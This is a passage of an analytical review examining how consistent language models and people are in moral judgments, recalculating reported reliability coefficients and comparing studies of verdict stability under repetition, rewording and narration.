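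Comparing the models in pairs gives the smallest possible residual. Measure each model's six dilemma averages from the model's own mean. If two models' totals over 18 scores differ by a number that leaves a remainder *r* when divided by six, the squared differences between their six values add up to at least *r*(6 − *r*)/54. Adding these minimums over all 78 pairs and dividing by 13 gives a residual sum of squares of 0.604. Dividing that by 60, the usual (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1), gives an EMS of 0.010, so the highest possible value is

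ICC(3,1) = (0.405 − 0.010) / (0.405 + 5 × 0.010) = 0.87

This second ceiling holds only if each cell is the average of three whole-number scores, as the eighteenths suggest. The coefficient for an average over six dilemmas could still be as high as 0.98. The researchers may have computed that coefficient, although their claim is about single dilemmas.

### Recalculating from single scores

The heatmap and the model averages together give the number of times each model received each stage.

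| Model | Average stage | 4s | 5s | 6s | Highest possible ICC(2,1) with prompts in the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 18 | Undefined |
| Qwen3-80B | 5.67 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.56 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.50 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.50 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.33 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B Coder | 5.33 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 1.00 |
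| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.28 | 0 | 13 | 5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 5.22 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.22 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.22 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.17 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.00 | 0 | 18 | 0 | Undefined |

The counts are enough for a one-way coefficient with models as targets. For Ministral, the squared distances from its average add up to 2.5, and dividing by 17 gives a variance of 0.147. The mean of this variance over all 13 models is the within-target mean square, WMS, which comes to 0.221. With 18 scores per model, BMS is 18 × 0.0675, or 1.215. The coefficients are

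ICC(1,1) = (1.215 − 0.221) / (1.215 + 17 × 0.221) = 0.20

ICC(1,18) = (1.215 − 0.221) / 1.215 = 0.82

About a fifth of the variance in a single score therefore comes from differences between models. Even the coefficient for the average of all 18 scores is below 0.90. Removing the average effects of dilemma and prompt from the error would raise the single-score coefficient only to about 0.24.

The share of identical scores leads to a similar conclusion. Two scores picked at random from the same model match 59% of the time, averaged over the 13 models, compared with 50% for two scores picked at random from the whole set. Knowing a model's earlier scores therefore helps only a little in predicting whether its next answer will score a 5 or a 6.

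### Recalculating one model at a time

The three prompts are the natural choice of rows for calculating a separate ICC for each model. The table's last column gives the highest ICC(2,1) that any arrangement of a model's 18 scores could produce in this layout.

Ministral's scores show how the limit arises. Its ICC would be highest if its three 6s all belonged to one prompt, which would then average 5.5 while the other two averaged 5. BMS would be 0.5, and JMS and EMS would both be 0.1. ICC(2,1) would then be (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 0.40, and ICC(3,1) would be the same. Kasat and colleagues describe Ministral's consistency as nearly perfect, which is true in the everyday sense, since it received a 5 in 15 cases out of 18, but the narrow spread of its scores keeps its ICC low.

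In this layout, eight models cannot have a coefficient above 0.90 with either ICC(2,1) or ICC(3,1), and for two more the coefficient is undefined. The remaining three could exceed 0.90 only if the prompt almost entirely determined the stage, which would contradict the finding that prompting makes no difference. DeepSeek R1, for instance, would reach 1 if one prompt always produced stage 6 and the other two always produced stage 5.

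The claim still fails if dilemmas are put in the rows and prompts in the columns. The coefficients for five of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B) still cannot exceed 0.90, and two are still undefined. Besides, a high value in this layout would be evidence against rigidity.

The unpublished scores of the three separate responses might give higher values. A coefficient above 0.90 is quite possible if the rows are the 18 combinations of dilemma and prompt and the columns are the repeated responses. It would show that a model responds consistently when it receives the same prompt again.

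### How far the recalculation can be trusted

All of this depends on tables that do not fully agree. If every model answered every dilemma the same number of times, the average stage should be the same whether it is calculated across models, dilemmas or individual responses. The stage percentages in the main text imply an average of 5.12, the model averages imply 5.38 and the dilemma averages imply 5.44. Rounding cannot explain these gaps. Missing responses might explain the difference between 5.38 and 5.44, but they are unlikely to explain the drop to 5.12.

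The ceiling of 0.81 is vulnerable to this problem because it combines the model averages with the dilemma averages, and the two may come from different sets of scores. The ceilings for individual models don't use the dilemma averages, but they do depend on the heatmap. If the percentages in the main text are right instead, the scores vary more than the heatmap suggests, and combining those percentages with the published model averages would put the single-score coefficient below 0.10. The raw scores would show which figures are right, and the researchers could release them with little effort.

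### Steady stages, changing verdicts

The observation behind the coefficient could still be right even though the coefficient fails. The dilemma averages span a third of a stage on a six-stage scale. Each average comes from 39 scores, so chance alone would give the averages a variance of about 0.006. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 0.0163 leaves about 0.010, so the real differences between dilemmas have a standard deviation of roughly a tenth of a stage.

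These are averages over all the models, so opposite movements can cancel out. DeepSeek V3.1 has nine 5s and nine 6s, so it could have received a 5 on three dilemmas and a 6 on the other three. But all the models except GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout scored only 5s and 6s, so none of them can have moved by more than one stage.

The case for uniform stages is even stronger if one merges Stages 5 and 6, as Kohlberg's later manual does, since 230 of the 234 scores in the heatmap then fall into a single category. But the one-way coefficient drops from 0.20 to 0.05, because merging the stages removes nearly all the variation between models. The plain counts would have supported Kasat and colleagues' argument better than the ICC does.

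The models' stages were uniform, but their verdicts differed between dilemmas. The researchers classified each action as breaking or following a rule. The models almost always chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and broken promise dilemmas, and almost always followed it in the doctor dilemma. The Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas fell in between. In the caption to the chart of these results, the researchers conclude that the dilemma, not the model, determines the action.

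That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their claim that models give the same output whatever the input, because the verdict is part of the output and it changed with the story. The change doesn't prove that the models reasoned well about each case, since these dilemmas are famous and a model may simply have learned the usual answer to each. But it does show that a model can score at a high stage on all six dilemmas and still give answers that depend heavily on the dilemma.

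## Checking the result with repetition, rewording and verdicts

In Kasat and colleagues' study, the models' stage scores hardly changed between dilemmas, but their verdicts varied. Other researchers have tested whether verdicts also change when the dilemma stays the same and only the run, wording or layout of the question differs. They found that most models largely repeat their verdicts when given an identical prompt, and that recent models' verdicts stay fairly stable after small edits. The same models often reach a different verdict when the narrator's voice or the instructions change.

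### Asking the same question again

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged it twice because of cost.

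The researchers measured self-consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, using dilemmas as rows and runs as columns. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It is negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance.

| Model | Alpha across runs | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 | Other party at fault (87%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | Other party at fault (75%) |
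| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | Nobody at fault (39%) |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 | Other party at fault (88%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | Other party at fault (55%) |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | Other party at fault (61%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | Narrator at fault (79%) |

Alpha between models ranged from −0.64 to only 0.33. In one post, the narrator refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister. Two models blamed the narrator, two the sister, two nobody and one both. The researchers picked this post partly because it split opinion widely. On most posts, three to five of the seven models agreed.

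The exact alpha values should be treated with some caution. The reported value for Claude Haiku and Mistral is −0.64, but if the five verdicts count as unordered categories, the published verdict shares put the lowest possible alpha for this pair at about −0.45, even if the two models never agreed. The software probably treated the labels as points on a numerical scale, so the results depend partly on how the researchers numbered them. The verdict shares also support the broad finding of low agreement between models. Claude Haiku blamed the other party in 87% of posts and Mistral in 8%, so they must have disagreed on most of them.

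In their later study of rewording, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested repetition on newer models. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%. For 200 dilemmas they also collected 15 answers per model and calculated the normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −(1/log *K*) × Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers that give a particular verdict, and *K* is the number of possible verdicts, here five. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. A 12–3 split between two verdicts gives 0.31. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Unlike alpha or the ICC, entropy is defined even for a model that gives every dilemma the same verdict.

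### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study that gave language models Moral Machine scenarios. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model has to choose which group of people or animals dies. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all the moral preferences calculated from its choices reversed.

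The original scenarios did not assign the case labels evenly, so a preference for a label could look like a moral preference. For instance, options that favoured pets over people appeared as Case 1 about three times as often as they appeared as Case 2. A model that always picked Case 2 would therefore seem to value people over pets.

Oh and Demberg generated 50,000 balanced scenarios and gave them to four open models in 16 formulations. The formulations differed in their labels, the order of the options, their punctuation and whether they closed with an instruction or a question.

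| Model | Answers changed by "(A)" and "(B)" | Average change from other edits, original labels | Same answer in all 16 formulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 48% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 34% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 16% | 12.6% |

The last column is a strict test because an answer must stay the same under all 15 alternative formulations. If each one independently changed just 10% of answers, only about 21% would stay the same throughout. The other two columns better show what a single edit does, and for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, the effect is much smaller.

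Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but their breakdown by type of choice supports a narrower conclusion. They used pairs of options that differed in only one respect and counted a verdict as changed if it differed across three formulations. On average, Llama 3.1 70B changed 16% of its verdicts when choosing between people and pets, 22% when choosing between more and fewer lives, and 70% when choosing between men and women. A respondent who sees no moral reason to spare a man over a woman has to pick arbitrarily, so changing the answer there is not a sign of poor reasoning. The changed verdicts on people and pets are more worrying, even though they were less frequent.

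When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models chose well across the variations, so the instability wasn't simply a failure to understand the task. However, these are all older models, and the rewording test did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which appeared elsewhere in the study.

### Changing the story or the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 newer posts from the same Reddit forum to test four larger models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the most common verdict in three runs of the original post. The researchers also tried three changes to the instructions without changing the post.

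| Change | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Remove a sentence | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Add that everyone supports the narrator | 9.1% |
| Add that the narrator feels at fault | 10.5% |
| Add that the other party often behaves badly | 10.6% |
| Add that the narrator feels justified | 11.0% |
| Add that most people blame the narrator | 11.6% |
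| Add that the narrator has reacted this way before | 12.1% |
| Keep the first person but remove the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retell the story in the third person | 27.3% |
| Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Move the instructions to the system message | 22.5% |
| Give only the post, with no instructions or labels | 55.0% |

Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt for developers' standing instructions, flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. Of the flips that followed changes to the posts, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

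In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After Gemini replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him. In general, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

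A changed verdict is not always an error. An added detail that the other party often behaves badly is relevant evidence, and even a change of narrator can alter how responsible someone seems. The measured effect of narration may also partly reflect differences in the instructions, which the paper describes as tailored to each format in one place and identical across conditions in another.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the small edits as harmless because their flip rate, 7.5% on average, lies within the models' "noise floor" of 4–13%. But the noise floor is too high a threshold for this comparison. It is the share of dilemmas on which three unchanged runs did not all agree, and three runs have more chances to disagree than the single new answer that determines a flip. If a model's answer to a dilemma varies between two verdicts, a fourth run would differ from the majority of the first three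 between a third and two-thirds as often as those three would fail to agree. With GPT-4.1's noise floor of 3.9%, chance alone would therefore flip 1.3–2.6% of verdicts, well below the 7.3% observed with small edits. But for DeepSeek V3, chance could explain the whole effect.

The researchers also conclude that instructions matter more than anything in the story. The 55% is large, but it depends on another model that sorted free-form advice into the five verdicts, and two people doing the same sorting agreed on only 66% of responses. For the other two changes to the instructions, the comparison is weaker because the samples differed. The researchers tested instructions on a smaller set with equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas the other party was at fault in 56% of verdicts on the original posts. That verdict was also the most stable, so the smaller set contained a larger share of dilemmas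 whose verdicts changed easily.

When answers to a dilemma varied before an edit, the verdict was more likely to flip after it. The correlation between this variation, measured as entropy, and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the main analysis, though the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts.

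### Models from 2026

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and each model gave the same verdict on whether an act was permissible in at least nine of the ten pairs. Madur concludes that these models are substantially more robust to paraphrase than research on earlier models would predict.

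Across five models and two settings, the verdict changed in 6 of 100 comparisons, close to the 7.5% that GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries showed after small edits, so the results don't establish an improvement. Retelling stories from another point of view changed far more verdicts in the older models, but Madur did not test this. With only ten pairs per setting, a model's true rate of agreement could also differ from the observed rate by about 20 percentage points.

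Models agreed much more in Madur's study than in the Reddit studies, with an alpha of 0.78. But Madur's scenarios included many textbook cases, for which the models may have learned the usual answer, and the models chose between two verdicts instead of five. Alpha was only 0.08 on the 21 scenarios that divided the models, partly because Madur selected those scenarios for their disagreement.

Frontier models still differ in which requests they carry out. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a moral duty such as honesty. Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused.

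### Answers that contradict each other

Repeating or rewording a question can show that a verdict changes, but a model may also give stable answers that contradict one another. *TrolleyBench* (2025) looks for such contradictions by following a dilemma with clarifying and contradictory yes-or-no questions. Its Ethical Consistency Index and entropy-based Inconsistency Score together measure contradictions and variation in the responses. DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1-mini were only moderately consistent.

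Entropy cannot replace a check for contradictions. Suppose a model always answers yes both when asked whether to divert the runaway tram and when asked whether diverting it would be wrong. Each question has an entropy of 0, yet the answers conflict. The ICC would be even less suitable if the two questions were the columns, because it is higher when scores match. It would count a coherent respondent's yes to one question and no to the other as disagreement.

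Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked whether models contradict themselves even when a prompt assigns them one ethical theory. Three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) each answered three variants of a scenario as a follower of duty-based ethics, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and the researchers compared the answers in pairs.

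Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Three answers yield only three pairs, so the extremes may rest on very few comparisons. For example, seven contradictions in nine pairs would give 78%. The variants also raised slightly different moral tensions, which could justify some differences between the answers. The method is still useful for free-form advice, because it can detect a conflict between two long answers that contain no explicit yes or no.

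### How steady stages and movable verdicts fit together

A stage score reflects the style of a justification, not the choice it defends, and the reasons at the top of Kohlberg's scale are general enough to support either side. DeepSeek V3 blamed the man in the caffeine story for failing to respect his girlfriend's autonomy. One could also appeal to autonomy to clear him, because he only asked a question and the choice remained hers. An LLM judge might well place both explanations at Stage 5, although nobody has scored them.

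A model's general principles can also fail to predict its judgments of particular cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review, describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two moral tests, one on abstract values and one on concrete situations. Within each test, the models had a Cronbach's alpha comparable to that of people. But their abstract values explained only 1–10% of the variance in their concrete judgments, compared with 17–38% for people. Cronbach's alpha equals ICC(3,*k*), so a respectable ICC on one test was little guide to the models' answers on the other.

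In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding its arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight competing arguments for each dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for those it judged best. Its style became more prescriptive, with many more uses of "must" and "should", and the shift was mostly in the same direction whichever of five ethical theories the prompt assigned.

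| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row covers ambiguous dilemmas, where training more than halved the effect of order. Yet the model still sided with whoever told the story in almost half of cases, and it became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing. Its firmer style of argument therefore came with more consistency across orderings, but not across narrators or framings. The result fits the hypothesis of moral ventriloquism, since training on arguments changed the model's language without improving its judgment. However, it comes from one small model and does not show that training had the same effect on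 commercial models.

In Madur's results, however, the reasons changed more often than the verdicts. Turning on extended reasoning changed 1–9% of verdicts, depending on the model, but 9–19% of the labels the models gave their own ethical approach, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological". Some of this difference is expected, since the models chose from six labels but only two verdicts. The label also varied between repeated calls on 4–22 of the 100 scenarios. A change of label does not necessarily change the Kohlberg stage, because a judge can place both kinds of argument near the top of the scale.

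A direct test would be to reword the dilemmas and score both the stage and the verdict of every response. If the verdict changed while the stage stayed at 5, that would be strong evidence that the two vary separately. If both changed, the uniform stages in Kasat and colleagues' study might be due more to the six dilemmas and three prompts it used.

### Choosing a measure for verdicts

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
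|---|---|---|
| Does a model repeat its verdict on an identical prompt? | Share of identical verdicts, or normalised entropy | A model that ignores the story can look perfectly steady |
| Does the verdict survive a rewording? | Flip rate, compared with the rate for a single unchanged run | Some rewordings add or remove relevant facts |
| Do repeated verdicts agree more than chance would predict? | Kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same |
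| Do separate answers conflict? | Share of pairs that contradict each other | Someone has to decide what counts as a contradiction |
| Does the stage stay the same across dilemmas? | Standard deviation within each model, with ICC(2,1) alongside | Says nothing about the verdict |

The ICC is unsuitable for verdicts with more than two unordered options because its value depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to them. Suppose a model judges three quarrels twice. It blames the narrator both times in the first and the other party both times in the second. In the third, it blames both parties in one run and nobody in the other. If the verdicts are numbered 1 for the narrator, 2 for the other party, 3 for both and 4 for nobody, ICC(2,1) is 0.90. If they are numbered 1 for both, 2 for the narrator, 3 for the other party and 4 for nobody, the same answers give −0.50.

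Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem, since swapping 0 and 1 leaves the ICC unchanged. With dilemmas in the rows and runs in the columns, the ICC can measure how well a model repeats its verdicts. The flip rate should still be reported with it, because yes-or-no verdicts are especially prone to restricted spread.

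## How consistent people are across moral dilemmas

People also change their moral verdicts when they face the same dilemma twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 adults to judge six dilemmas on two occasions about a week apart. More than half (54%) switched sides on at least one dilemma. This result concerns stability over time, whereas the claim that people have an ICC "well below 0.60" concerns their answers to different dilemmas. Most of the figures psychologists have published on both questions are correlations between two occasions or coefficients for a whole questionnaire, which have to be converted before they can be compared with an ICC for a single dilemma.

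### What the "structured whole" predicts

Kohlberg claimed that a stage of moral reasoning is a structured whole. In *Measuring Moral Judgment*, which compares the two main tests of moral reasoning, Elm and Weber (1994) describe his stages as "hard", meaning that a person is at one stage at a time and reasons at that stage in every situation, except during a short transition to the next. If this were exactly true and the scoring were free of error, each person would get the same score on every dilemma, and ICC(2,1) would be 1 in any group whose members were at different stages.

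James Rest, the psychologist who developed the Defining Issues Test from Kohlberg's scheme, proposed "soft" stages instead, in which a person's reasoning is a mixture of several adjacent stages. On this view, a row of 3s, 4s and 5s would be normal, and a coefficient well below 1 would not indicate confusion.

Kohlberg separated the content of an answer from its structure, and his prediction of consistency applies only to structure. Someone may talk about life in one dilemma and property in the next without changing stage. The stage depends on the kind of reason behind the concern. In Elm and Weber's example, one person cares about the law because it keeps society in order, which is Stage 4 reasoning, and another cares about it for fear of going to jail, which is Stage 2. To refute the structured whole, a critic has to show that the same person moves between these kinds of reasons, not just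 between topics.

### The Moral Judgment Interview

Kohlberg tested this with the Moral Judgment Interview, a series of dilemmas and open questions that includes the Heinz story. Anne Colby and Kohlberg published a 17-step scoring manual for it in 1987. A scorer breaks the interview into separate judgments, matches each one with examples in the manual and works out a stage from the matches. Elm and Weber say scoring had been a problem for Kohlberg's group for years, and they credit the later manual with clearer distinctions between stages.

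The interview favours uniform scores in some ways. Its questions are about what a person should do, never what the respondent would do, and Kohlberg's group aimed to find the highest stage a person expressed. Elm and Weber point out that a Stage 4 reasoner can still view a situation from a Stage 2 or 3 standpoint. The interview may therefore show the best reasoning people can produce, which could well vary less than their everyday reasoning.

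Kohlberg's defenders can therefore reply to anyone who finds lower-stage reasoning outside the interview that the person was capable of higher-stage reasoning but did not use it. This is reasonable, but it narrows the theory. If the structured whole covers only how people can reason when an interviewer presses them, it doesn't predict how consistently they will reason in situations such as a quarrel with a neighbour or a decision at work.

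Elm and Weber regard the interview as reliable and cite correlations that Colby and colleagues published in 1983, but they give no figures and do not say whether the correlations compare scorers, occasions or versions of the test. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite a retest correlation of only 0.44 from 1977, and one of 0.72 for a later written measure in Kohlberg's tradition. The 0.44 figure dates from ten years before the manual was published, so the interview may have become more reliable since.

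Neither scorer agreement nor retest stability directly measures consistency across dilemmas, because both could be perfect even if a person's stage varied from one dilemma to another.

### Dilemmas close to home

Critics of the structured whole have mostly looked for changes of stage in dilemmas that people meet in their own lives. Elm and Weber recommend both tests but warn of "story pull", the tendency to reason at different levels depending on how familiar a situation is. They cite three studies of it from between 1970 and 1990 and say it could account for significant variation in people's responses. They also expect business dilemmas to bring out different stages from broader social ones, because a manager who reads a story unrelated to business may answer as an ordinary member of society rather than as a manager. Weber wrote two business dilemmas to use alongside the Heinz dilemma in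 interviews with managers.

*Real-Life Moral Judgment*, Wark's thesis at Simon Fraser University, examined the same question in three studies. In the first, 30 men and 30 women read descriptions of real-life dilemmas and listed the main issues they saw in each. Their lists depended partly on the dilemma and partly on the person. In the third, 40 men and 40 women judged Kohlberg's dilemmas and four from their own experience, two antisocial and two prosocial.

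The first study shows that people respond to the particulars of a case. This is compatible with Kohlberg's theory, because seeing a different issue changes the content of an answer but may not change its structure. Testing the theory requires stage scores for the same people on several dilemmas.

The design of the third study supplies such scores, but an ICC computed from them would be hard to interpret because each person brings different personal dilemmas. Someone whose dilemmas were about office gossip cannot be compared fairly with someone whose dilemmas were about a dying parent. A two-way analysis needs dilemmas that everybody answers, as in Kohlberg's set. Only the one-way form would fit the personal dilemmas, and it counts differences between dilemmas as error without showing how large they are.

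### How the choice of people changes the coefficient

Kohlberg's followers usually describe consistency as the share of a person's reasoning that falls at that person's main stage. This share does not determine the ICC, which also depends on how far apart different people's main stages are. The following table shows the single-dilemma ICC for two invented groups. In both groups, answers outside a person's main stage are one stage above or below it, equally often, and no dilemma brings out higher stages than another.

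| Answers at the main stage | Group with Stages 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally common | Group with Stages 3 and 4 equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 67% | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.33 |

In the middle row, a third of each person's answers are one stage off, so the variance within people is 0.33. The main stages have a variance of 1.25 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, which makes the coefficients 1.25/1.58 and 0.25/0.58.

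The first group resembles a study that includes both children and adults, and the second resembles a sample of adults from similar backgrounds. People in the two groups are equally consistent, yet the first group's coefficient is far above 0.60 and the second's is well below it. A long study like Kohlberg's, which followed boys into adulthood, would probably give a high coefficient if it pooled the ages. A human benchmark therefore needs a description of the people sampled.

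### Questionnaires, stepped down to one dilemma

The Defining Issues Test uses ready-made statements instead of interviews. After each dilemma, respondents rate and rank the statements by how much they matter to the decision. The main result, the P score, is the weighted percentage of Stage 5 and 6 statements among the four they rank highest. The full test has six dilemmas, three of them Kohlberg's, and a short version has three.

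Recognising a good reason is easier than producing one, so people tend to score at more advanced levels of reasoning on the test than in the interview. Rest included lofty but meaningless statements to catch respondents who simply choose impressive language, and researchers discard the results of people who choose too many of them. An LLM judge scoring free text has no comparable safeguard unless researchers add one.

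Elm and Weber report reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.80, depending on which version researchers use. They do not say which kind of coefficient this is. If the lower figure belongs to the short version, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.82 for the full one, close to the 0.80 reported. Solving the formula for a single dilemma gives

*r*(1) = *r*(*k*) / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × *r*(*k*))

where *k* is the number of dilemmas. The result is 0.70/1.60, or 0.44, from the short version and 0.80/2.00, or 0.40, from the full one.

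The values 0.44 and 0.40 are estimates of ICC(3,1) for one dilemma if the published figures are Cronbach's alphas, and upper limits on it if the published figures are retest correlations. Someone who always appeals to rights in the Heinz story and never in a story about a school newspaper will probably do the same two weeks later, which raises the retest correlation even though the person reasons differently about the two stories. In either case, the ICC for one dilemma is below 0.60, provided that a person's chance errors on different dilemmas are unrelated.

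*The moral justification scale* describes a questionnaire that measures the two moral orientations Gilligan distinguished, care for other people and abstract justice. It has six vignettes, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.75 for the care scores and 0.64 for the justice scores. The estimated reliabilities for a single vignette are 0.33 and 0.23. These could be lower still if statements about the same vignette resemble one another more than statements about different vignettes, since alpha would then partly reflect similarity within vignettes as well as consistency across them.

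The scale's developers deliberately introduced some of the inconsistency by writing two vignettes to raise questions of care, two to raise questions of justice and two to raise both. A person who noticed the difference would rely on care in some vignettes and on justice in others. The scale also measures an orientation, which is different from a Kohlberg stage.

The retest correlations for total scores over about two weeks were 0.61 for care and 0.69 for justice. The care correlation is reported as significant only at p < 0.05. A correlation of that size would normally reach a stricter level with 20 people, so the retest sample was probably smaller than 20.

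### The same verdict a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study provides much better evidence about stability, though for verdicts and not for reasons. In each of their six dilemmas, somebody could save five people by sacrificing one. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a scale from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 as neutral. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories seem less familiar. Of the 288 people who completed both rounds attentively, 241 also gave usable answers in a third round after another week.

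| Dilemma | Retest correlation, rounds 1–2 | Retest correlation, rounds 2–3 | Changed rating, rounds 1–2 | Switched sides, rounds 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 0.68 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 0.65 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 0.85 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 0.69 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 0.74 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 0.77 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.74 | 49% | 14% |

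These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Like ICC(3,1), they ignore any general rise or fall in ratings between rounds. They also ignore changes in how widely people spread their ratings, which ICC(3,1) does not, so a positive Pearson correlation is never lower than ICC(3,1) for the same data.

The transplant dilemma, in which a surgeon can kill one patient for his organs, shows why the correlation should be read alongside other measures. People changed their rating of this dilemma far less often than their rating of any other, but its correlation was among the lowest. Few people approve of the killing, so most ratings were probably near the same end of the scale. When ratings vary little between people, a few large changes can lower the correlation. People who switched sides on this dilemma changed their rating by 4.55 points on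 average.

Switches were large in the other dilemmas too, averaging 3.56 points overall, so most cannot have been small changes from 3 to 5. They also did not come from just a few unusually inconsistent people. If switches had been distributed randomly among participants, at the rates in the table, about 41% of people would have made none, compared with the 46% who actually made none.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a change of mind based on new reasons should last, and used the third round to test this. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, and those who had switched sides had about five times the odds of switching again. Growing confidence does not explain the results either, since only 45% of changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint were towards the extreme.

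Chance, or something close to it, is therefore the most likely explanation for many of the changes. Such changes also seem to be common in moral judgment generally. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared dilemmas about sacrifice with two questionnaires on general moral attitudes and found similar stability on three measures. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise found that their average correlation was not unusual compared with published figures for other moral tests.

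Such noise limits how consistent people can appear across dilemmas. If the errors on two dilemmas are unrelated, the correlation between people's verdicts on them cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two retest correlations. For the gas and transplant dilemmas, that limit is √(0.55 × 0.61), or 0.58. Averaged over all 15 pairs of dilemmas, it is 0.65 with the first set of retest correlations and 0.73 with the second. So even people who applied one fixed attitude to all six dilemmas, but reported it with this much noise, would get a single-verdict coefficient far below 0.90.

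### From stable people to similar verdicts

A person's verdicts can be stable over time and still differ between dilemmas. Someone might always approve of diverting the runaway tram and always condemn the surgeon, for example. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see nothing wrong with this if the acts differ in some morally important way. A different verdict on the same act in the same circumstances does need an explanation.

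Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, came closer to studying both stability over time and similarity across dilemmas. They asked whether some people are reliably more utilitarian than others, meaning more willing to accept a harm that produces more good overall. In their first study, 122 adults said yes or no to five acts of sacrifice in two survey sessions at least eight days apart. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66.

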